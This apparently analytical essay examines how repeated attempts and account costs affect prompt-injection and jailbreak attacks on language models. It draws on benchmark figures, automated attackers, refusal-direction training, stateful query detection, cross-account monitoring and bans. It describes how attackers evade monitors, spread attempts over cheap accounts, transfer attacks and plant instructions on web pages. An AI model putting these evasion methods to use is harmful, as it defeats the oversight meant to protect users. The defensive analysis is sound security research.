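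Fable 5.1 seems to match the formula exactly, but its success rate is too low to show whether attempts are independent. The 0.07% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, which Anthropic rounds to 0.1%. If each success fell in a different one of the benchmark's 37 scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts at a random scenario would succeed about 1.0% of the time. If all five fell in the same scenario, the figure would be about 0.9%. The Opus 5 result has a similar problem, because the formula predicts anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7% for rates that round to 0.2%.

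### Successes fall in a few scenarios

Anthropic also publishes figures that test the formula more directly. For each set of runs, the Opus 5 card lists the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and graphical tests and ten in the browser test. The models reasoned in writing before they acted and had no extra safeguards.

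| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, if all had equal odds | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 |
| Opus 5, graphical computer use | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 |

In the graphical test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios. An attacker who knew only the overall average of 0.54% would expect to need about 128 attempts for an even chance of success, but nine are enough in the weak scenario.

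This clustering may occur because some scenarios are easier to attack, or because the attempts at a scenario are so alike that they succeed or fail together. The published totals don't separate the two causes, but similarity between attempts probably matters a lot in the browser test. Each browser environment contains attacks prepared in advance, so the ten attempts are probably ten runs of much the same text. Opus 5's 48 or so successes fell in 11 environments, where about 44% of attempts worked. An attacker whose text has failed several times in one environment would probably do better with a new one.

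A mass attacker who can find out which prepared text works can send that text to everyone, so the relevant figure for them is the 44% rather than the average of 3.7%.

The counts are also rough because the tests used only a few scenarios. The two percentages for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number used in the later graphical test. If the earlier test also had 14 scenarios, each one changed the result by about seven percentage points. In the July coding test, slightly fewer attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards than without them, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios with safeguards, compared with 8 without.

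### What counts as one attempt

Each attempt on Gray Swan's new benchmark uses a stored attack, and the attacker doesn't learn from failures. The firm chose the attacks because they worked against several models, and the September version has 1,804 of them. Gray Swan made 7,124 runs on Fable 5.1, about four per attack, so a series of 15 attempts must include several different texts.

In the coding and graphical tests, an automated attacker called Shade generated the attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade to find weaknesses through search and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer ones without further training. For the July graphical test, Gray Swan optimized Shade directly on the test cases.

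Which model is more robust can depend on the kind of attack. On the stored attacks, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.8% of the time against Claude Fable 5, according to the July results in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Against Shade in coding, Anthropic reported in September that 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 9.70% against Fable 5. Fable 5.1, the most robust model on the stored attacks, did only slightly better against Shade than Fable 5, with 9.26% of attempts succeeding and successful attacks in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

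Part of that gap may come from the older Opus 4.8. In the September tests, Anthropic's classifiers could pass a suspicious request to Opus 4.8, which answered in place of the newer model. Shade had trained on earlier Claude models and may have been especially good at attacking Opus 4.8. Opus 5, which Anthropic tested with the same fallback, rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, while Sonnet 5 stayed at 0.3%. On the stored attacks, though, the fallback made no difference to Fable 5.1's results.

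The set of stored attacks also changes. Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks between the July and September cards, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The test conditions changed too, so a difference between one model's July figure and another's September figure would reflect changes in the benchmark as much as differences between the models.

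People who write attacks in a competition tailor them to the models they are attacking, so those models do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic's September card therefore leaves out models that the recent competitions targeted.

The testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreak success against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Repeating the baseline attack would take 35 independent attempts to reach that rate. VentureBeat treats the result as evidence about persistence, but an attacker in a conversation can build on each answer, so the rise shows the strength of a different attack and is little evidence of what repeating the first one would achieve.

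Other developers publish less about repeated attempts. In a later comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave one robustness score, 0.963, in its GPT-5.5 system card for known attacks arriving through connected services. If that means 3.7% of attacks succeeded, the rate looks close to Opus 4.5's on one attempt, but the attacks were different and OpenAI gave no figure for further attempts. In its documents for Gemini 3, Google described better resistance but gave no rate. Meta reported that its protective software cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark, but this result reflects the software more than any particular model.

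Public statements about the newest models mostly compare them without giving attempt counts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant than Opus 5, and Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) discloses that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts, so an attacker who can get a user to paste something would start from a different p. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes the company's benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That may mean the model is hard to attack, or that the other benchmarks have become too easy.

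Graphical computer use remains a weak point in several of these tests. Within 15 attempts, the stored attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical computer use, 0.3% of the time in coding and never in other tool use. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same pattern for Claude Haiku 5.5. An average over all three settings would mislead anyone who uses only one of them.

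### Training can lower the whole curve

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, attack success on Gray Swan's July benchmark fell from 0.5% to 0.2% on one attempt and from 5.5% to 2.0% within fifteen attempts. Both rates dropped by a factor of about two and a half, while Shade's success in coding fell much further, from 7.03% to 0.56% of attempts. The benchmark and the attacker were the same for both models, so the improvement must come from the newer model, but the figures don't show which of its many changes helped.

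*Fail-Closed Alignment* is a cleaner test because the researchers changed only the training of existing open models. They start from the finding that a model's tendency to refuse depends heavily on one direction in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. They estimate this direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting it from the activations makes the model stop refusing. Jailbreaks often have a similar effect from outside the model. The six they examined all weakened the signal along this direction, by up to 83%.

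Their training method tries to give the model several separate ways to refuse:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it from the activations while the model reads harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.
4. Find the next direction, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and train again.

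An attack that suppresses one of these directions should leave the others working. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that the method cut the success rate of six jailbreaks by 90 to 97% compared with the original models, leaving an average of 1.6%. The models still answered 88.5% of the harmless prompts used to test for excessive refusal.

The method also holds up over many attempts, cutting Best-of-N jailbreaking's success rate on Llama 2-7B from 98% to 14% when the attacker had up to 7,200 attempts. This matters more here than the single-attempt results, because a defense that only made each attempt slightly less likely to succeed would still fail on nearly every request if the attacker kept trying. However, Llama 2-7B dates from 2023, and the attack wasn't adapted to the new training.

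OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an adaptive automated attacker that learns through self-play and finds weaknesses for the company to fix before release. OpenAI trains its models against this attacker, which it built partly because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason.

### Is a chance near zero small enough?

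On the pessimistic view, a lower chance of success per attempt, p, only makes the attacker try more times. At Fable 5.1's average rate of 0.07% on the stored attacks, an attacker would need about 990 attempts for a 50% chance of success if all targets are equally hard. Under the same assumption, raising the success rate against the retrained Llama 2-7B from 14% back to 98% would take about 187,000 attempts, 26 times as many as it took to reach 14%. A script sending one attempt per second would make that many in just over two days.

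Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes. With a million inboxes, each read by an agent, a 0.07% chance of success would still mean about 700 hijacked agents.

Safeguards that lower the attacker's chance of success per attempt don't always protect the most vulnerable scenario. In the July graphical test, Anthropic added probes that check incoming material for hidden instructions. The probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25%, but attackers still succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, the same number as without them. If it was the same scenario both times, the attacker's chance there fell from 7.5% to 3.5% per attempt, and the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success rose from nine to 20.

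The optimistic view relies on the other 13 scenarios. The clustered results suggest that many targets are far less likely than average to be compromised, so an attacker who has failed 200 times in a row has little reason to expect the next attempt to work. The remaining weaknesses are in a few places, where developers can find them and train against them. Real attackers also seldom have as much information about the target system as Shade has about its test scenarios, and repeated attempts raise their risk of detection.

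Two layers of protection can reduce the measured attack success rate to zero. In the browser test, Anthropic combined its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and all ten attempts in each of the 129 environments then failed against Opus 5. Against Claude Mythos 5, 29.7% of attempts succeeded without these safeguards and none succeeded with them. The Decoder suggested that the problem might be solved for browsers, but noted that OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be solved.

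A measured success rate of zero does not mean that p is zero. Ten failures in a row would still have a 5% chance of happening if p were 26%, as would 200 in a row if p were 1.5%. The results from all 129 environments make a high p unlikely in most of them, but a few percent of similar environments could still be breakable. The tests also reused attacks that professional testers had prepared, and someone who studied the two layers could look for texts that get past both.

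Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Both can be true, because an attacker can know that some text will always work without knowing how to find it or how many attempts the search will take.

A low p therefore protects a target if 1/p is much larger than the number of attempts anyone can make. Fable 5.1's rate on the stored attacks is low enough to protect against someone with 15 tries, but far too high to protect against someone with 10,000 equally good ones. Shade's coding attacks succeeded against the same model about once in eleven attempts, so 15 tries would often be enough in the weaker scenarios. Before relying on a figure near zero, a defender would need to know how many attempts an attacker can make and whether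 the test used attacks as good as the attacker's.

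## What each failed attempt costs the attacker

In most of the calculations so far, an attacker who fails loses only the time the attempt took. Police and ticket inspectors also check people at random, and those people can come back every day, but the checks work well because anyone caught is penalized.

### Airport checkpoints and train tickets

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose at random which approach roads get checkpoints. Three months later, they also began assigning dog patrols to terminals with it. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009) that the police can't check everything, and that someone who watches a fixed schedule can find the gaps. ARMOR gives higher odds to places where an attack would do more harm. Its designers assume that attackers can learn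 the odds but not that day's choices. In a small example from the paper, a defender who openly commits to choosing between two actions by coin toss gets a payoff of 3.5, compared with 2 if both sides choose at the same time.

An attacker who can watch many fresh draws from a randomized defense can average out the randomness, as a spammer does with a filter's noise. Watching an airport takes little effort, but a failed attempt will probably end in arrest.

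Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that a transport company should check each train passenger's ticket with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fare is 3 and the fine is 60, that is 5%. Over 100 trips, a passenger who never buys a ticket saves 300 in fares and pays five fines on average, which also total 300. Knowing the exact odds and trying repeatedly don't help the passenger, because every trip carries the same risk.

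The same reasoning gives the condition that Lisý and colleagues used for random detection thresholds. With a gain G from success, a penalty L for being caught and a probability q of being caught, an attempt is worth making only if

(1 − q)G > qL.

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the defender has to catch only one attempt in ten.

A filter that only blocks a message keeps L, the attacker's loss from each failure, close to zero. But even a small penalty can deter an attacker if the filter is good. A safeguard that stops 99.8% of attempts deters an attacker once L exceeds 1/499 of the gain from a success.

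Random checks don't deter people who can tell when no check is coming. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits and an opponent who can count them. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the opponent obeys the rules while any visits remain.

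### What a ban adds

An online service usually can't fine an attacker, but it can close the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the service notices a failed attempt and closes the account with probability d. An attempt then leads to success with probability p, to a ban with probability (1 − p)d, or to an unnoticed failure, after which the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the ban is therefore

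p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The figures for the one-account spammer in the opening example come from the same formula. With p = 0.2%, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's stored attacks, and d = 50%, each account has a 0.4% chance of success, so an attacker would need about 250 accounts for each success.

With the ban, the attacker still needs 500 attempts on average but has to spread them over 250 accounts. The penalty L for a failed attempt is d times the price of an account, so the ban deters attackers only if accounts are expensive compared with what a success is worth.

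Many accounts are very cheap. Opening one typically requires a code sent to a phone number, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the price of a verification, averaged over a year, at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo identification. Services that check identity documents are harder to cheat, but Fadilpašić's *Web fraud enters a new age* (2026) reports that complete synthetic identities able to pass such checks sell for as little as $200.

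The table shows what one success would cost in accounts alone if p is 0.2%.

| Failed attempts that lead to a ban | Accounts per success | At $0.26 each | At $4.93 each | At $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | $1.60 | $30 | $1,200 |
| 10% | 51 | $13 | $250 | $10,000 |
| 50% | 250 | $65 | $1,200 | $50,000 |
| 100% | 500 | $130 | $2,500 | $100,000 |

These prices are only a rough guide for language models, since the Cambridge index covers social media and commercial platforms. Verifications also fail, mostly because platforms have learned to recognize virtual phone numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A buyer who had to pay for the failures too would spend about $310 at the 21% rate instead of $65. If the provider required a $20 payment before each account's first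 use, the buyer would spend another $5,000.

Even the lowest account prices can stop a mass mailer. The spammers that Kanich and colleagues studied made one sale for every 12.5 million messages. If a sale brought in $100, a spammer who bought an account for $0.26 would have to send about 32,500 messages from it to break even before the provider closed it. But $65 would hardly deter someone who wants a single forbidden answer and would pay thousands of dollars for it.

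The formula also assumes that p stays the same. In the one graphical scenario where 7.5% of attacks on Opus 5 worked, an attacker facing the same 50% risk of a ban would need only seven accounts. A banned attacker keeps what they have learned, so p may rise from one account to the next.

### Bans that hit honest users

The defender can't simply raise d, because a system that flags more readily also flags more honest people. Suppose it wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, and the first flag closes the account. An honest user who makes 1,000 requests then has a 63% chance of losing their account. The service can wait for several flags before closing an account. The table assumes that flags are independent, that the attacker has p = 0.2%, and that the system flags half of all failed attempts.

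| Flags before a ban | Honest users banned within 1,000 requests | Accounts per success for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 250 |
| 3 | 8% | 84 |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 26 |

Banning a user after ten flags instead of one lets the attacker make about ten times as many attempts before each ban. But it almost eliminates mistaken bans, because an honest user would have to trigger ten rare false flags, while the attacker is flagged on every second attempt.

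In practice, mistakes are less evenly spread across users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of someone who submits stills from a security camera. The images closely resemble one another, so a defense that looks for similar queries may flag them repeatedly, and this user could reach ten flags as quickly as an attacker.

Mistaken penalties also weaken the deterrent slightly. In Avenhaus's model of arms inspections, a state that obeys the treaty may still suffer from a false alarm, which makes obeying less attractive. If the gain and the penalty are equal and there are no false alarms, the inspector has to detect half the violations to deter cheating. If false alarms hit 10% of those who obey and do half as much harm as the real penalty, the inspector has to detect 52.5%.

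### Rate limits and near-duplicate queries

The simplest way to respond to a series of attempts is to limit their rate. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) reported in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that Google's image-labeling service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the 13,400 queries that one of their attacks needed would take less than eight minutes. With a limit of ten attempts a day, an attacker with p = 0.2% would need about 35 days for an even chance of success, or one day with 35 accounts.

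Chen and colleagues proposed a defense for image classifiers that takes account of what the queries look like. An attacker who searches for the decision boundary, without a copy of the model, has to submit many slightly different versions of one image. Honest users seldom do that. The defense works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each submitted image into 256 numbers, chosen so that images that look alike get similar numbers.
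2. The system compares these numbers with those of the user's earlier queries and finds the 50 closest.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, the system flags the query. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.
4. The service closes the account, and the attacker has to open a new one.

Chen and colleagues measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose for each altered image that fooled the classifier. One standard attack took 14,720 queries and lost 288 accounts, and another took 325,200 queries and lost 6,377. Both lost one account for every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a system that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The researchers then designed attacks that disguised the similarity between queries. The best of these lost 97 accounts, or one for about every 138 queries.

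The average of 97 accounts appears to cover only successful runs, and the attack succeeded in 76% of runs. If failed runs lost as many accounts, each success would take about 128 accounts, which would cost $33 at the American price for phone verification. An attacker who didn't want to lose any accounts would have to wait for the system to delete old queries. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the system kept queries for 100 hours, the best attack would take over a year on one account. If it instead kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out old ones by submitting random images, which would raise the bill for queries from about $20 to about $1,500.

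The service can also randomize when it acts. Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account a random number of queries after the flag, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. An attacker could average out this randomness too, but would lose an account for each observation. The delay does give the attacker some extra queries. With a schedule that allows at most 10% more queries, the best attack would still lose about 88 accounts.

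This defense does little against someone who needs few queries. It can't flag an account until it has sent 50 images, and by then an attacker who resends one image with a 1% chance of passing a randomized classifier has a 39% chance of having succeeded. It also can't stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified image, since trying 13 unrelated pictures would usually be enough to find one.

Another method, boundary detection, flags accounts that send many inputs for which the classifier's top two labels are almost tied. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* points out that an attacker who can produce such inputs is probably already close to success.

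### One history for all accounts

If each account has its own history, an attacker can divide the queries among many accounts so that no single history contains enough similar images to reveal the attack. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, regard the per-account defense as trivially broken because fake accounts cost so little. Later designers therefore compared each query with the recent queries of all users. In one such system, Blacklight, the history lasts a day. Blacklight's designers estimated that an attacker who waited for a new history each time would need about three years to complete an attack.

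Blacklight rejects similar queries but doesn't ban accounts, since a ban does little to stop an attacker who has unlimited accounts. A detected attacker therefore loses only one query. Feng and colleagues showed that attackers can use these rejections to learn something about which queries the system treats as similar, and so avoid later rejections. Their improved attacks raised the success rate against four such defenses from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The researchers also tried to repair the defenses, with little success.

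Sequence detection may work better in some other settings. In tests on malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers evaded earlier defenses of this kind at least 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded the paper's own defense at most about 18% of the time. The paper came out a month before the attack by Feng and colleagues, so its tests don't show how the defense would perform against an attacker who learns from rejections.

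Counting more queries as similar would catch more attackers, but it would also falsely flag more owners of security cameras. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these defenses can detect at a given rate of false alarms. Designers had mostly chosen their thresholds by trial and error.

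### Watching a language model's users together

Language-model providers have a similar problem with attackers who split a harmful task among many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares ongoing conversations across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with earlier ones on related subjects from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and checks whether they belong to one campaign.

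This changes d, because a failed attempt that is too mild to get one account banned can still count against the whole group. In simulated traffic, the new monitor caught distributed cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. It added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, since few groups reach the slower review. After two months of testing by people trying to defeat it, Brown and colleagues found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts.

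The simulation had only 10 to 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A large provider probably has a much higher ratio, which makes false alarms matter more. The ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% per session, or 50,000 flags per million harmless sessions. A provider could use such flags to decide what to examine more closely, but not as grounds for a ban.

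In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an automated search had defeated strong classifiers but had raised many flags on accounts exempt from bans. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring across interactions.

A provider can also make an attacker lose more than an account after a failed attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. A shared warning can lead other companies to close the attacker's accounts too, and a police investigation raises L far above the price of a phone verification. But neither has much effect on attackers who can't be identified or who live where the authorities won't act.

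### Thousands of accounts at once

Some organizations can afford to lose very large numbers of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account. Phone verification for all the accounts, at $0.26 each, would have cost about $6,200, which is very little for an AI company.

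Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested in this way by around 90 to 99%. If each account now yields that much less, collecting another 16 million exchanges would take between 240,000 and 2.4 million accounts. The lower yield would hinder a company that needs millions of answers far more than a person who needs one.

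Governments can also make accounts more expensive. A verification costs about 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States. The Cambridge team argues that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation, and Britain made SIM farms illegal in April 2025. But many services let people register an account in one country and use it in another, so a buyer can often choose the cheapest country.

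### Attempts that the provider never sees

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. The provider of an open-weight model can't close these users' accounts or count their queries. A failed attempt uses a little of the user's computing time. The user can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, and then doesn't need to repeat queries.

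A private copy can also help someone attack a model that they can't download. Chen and colleagues point out that a defense that monitors queries can't detect an attack prepared entirely on another model. In their tests, the attacker trained a separate image classifier on the same data and looked for altered images that fooled it. The strongest attack raised the target's error rate from 7.8% to 73.8% without any test queries to the target. For spam filters, Nelson and colleagues had left open the question of how much a home-made copy reveals about the real one.

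One defense against transferred attacks is to train the target on attacks prepared against other models. When Chen and colleagues did this, none of the transferred attacks they tried raised the target's error rate above 16.4%. But the training also nearly doubled its error rate on unaltered images, to 14.6%.

Developers can also try to prevent copying. Anthropic argues that models trained on Claude's answers without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, so each successful copy gives attackers another model on which they can repeat harmful requests without risk. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so it can only make the model less capable of harm before release.

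### Traps that other people's agents walk into

An attacker only has to plant instructions on a web page once, and each AI agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt. If the agent's provider notices something suspicious and bans the account, it punishes the victim rather than the attacker, who may not even have an account.

The provider can block the page instead, for all its agents. Suppose an agent that resists the instructions reports the page with probability d, the first report blocks it everywhere at once, and agents that follow the instructions report nothing. The average number of agents that the page hijacks before the block is then

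p / ((1 − p)d).

With p = 0.2%, a page would hijack about two agents on average if only one in 1,000 failed attempts led to a report. If half of failed attempts led to a report, the attacker would need about 250 pages to hijack one agent. The attacker needs a new page after each block, much as the spammer needs a new account, but a page may cost almost nothing.

Real blocks are slower, and thousands of agents may read a popular page before anyone acts on the first report. The attacker can also put the same instructions on many sites, or reword them. A provider would therefore have to recognize the text as well as the address, which carries the same risk of false alarms as any other search for similar inputs. For example, an article that quotes the attack as a warning contains the same words.
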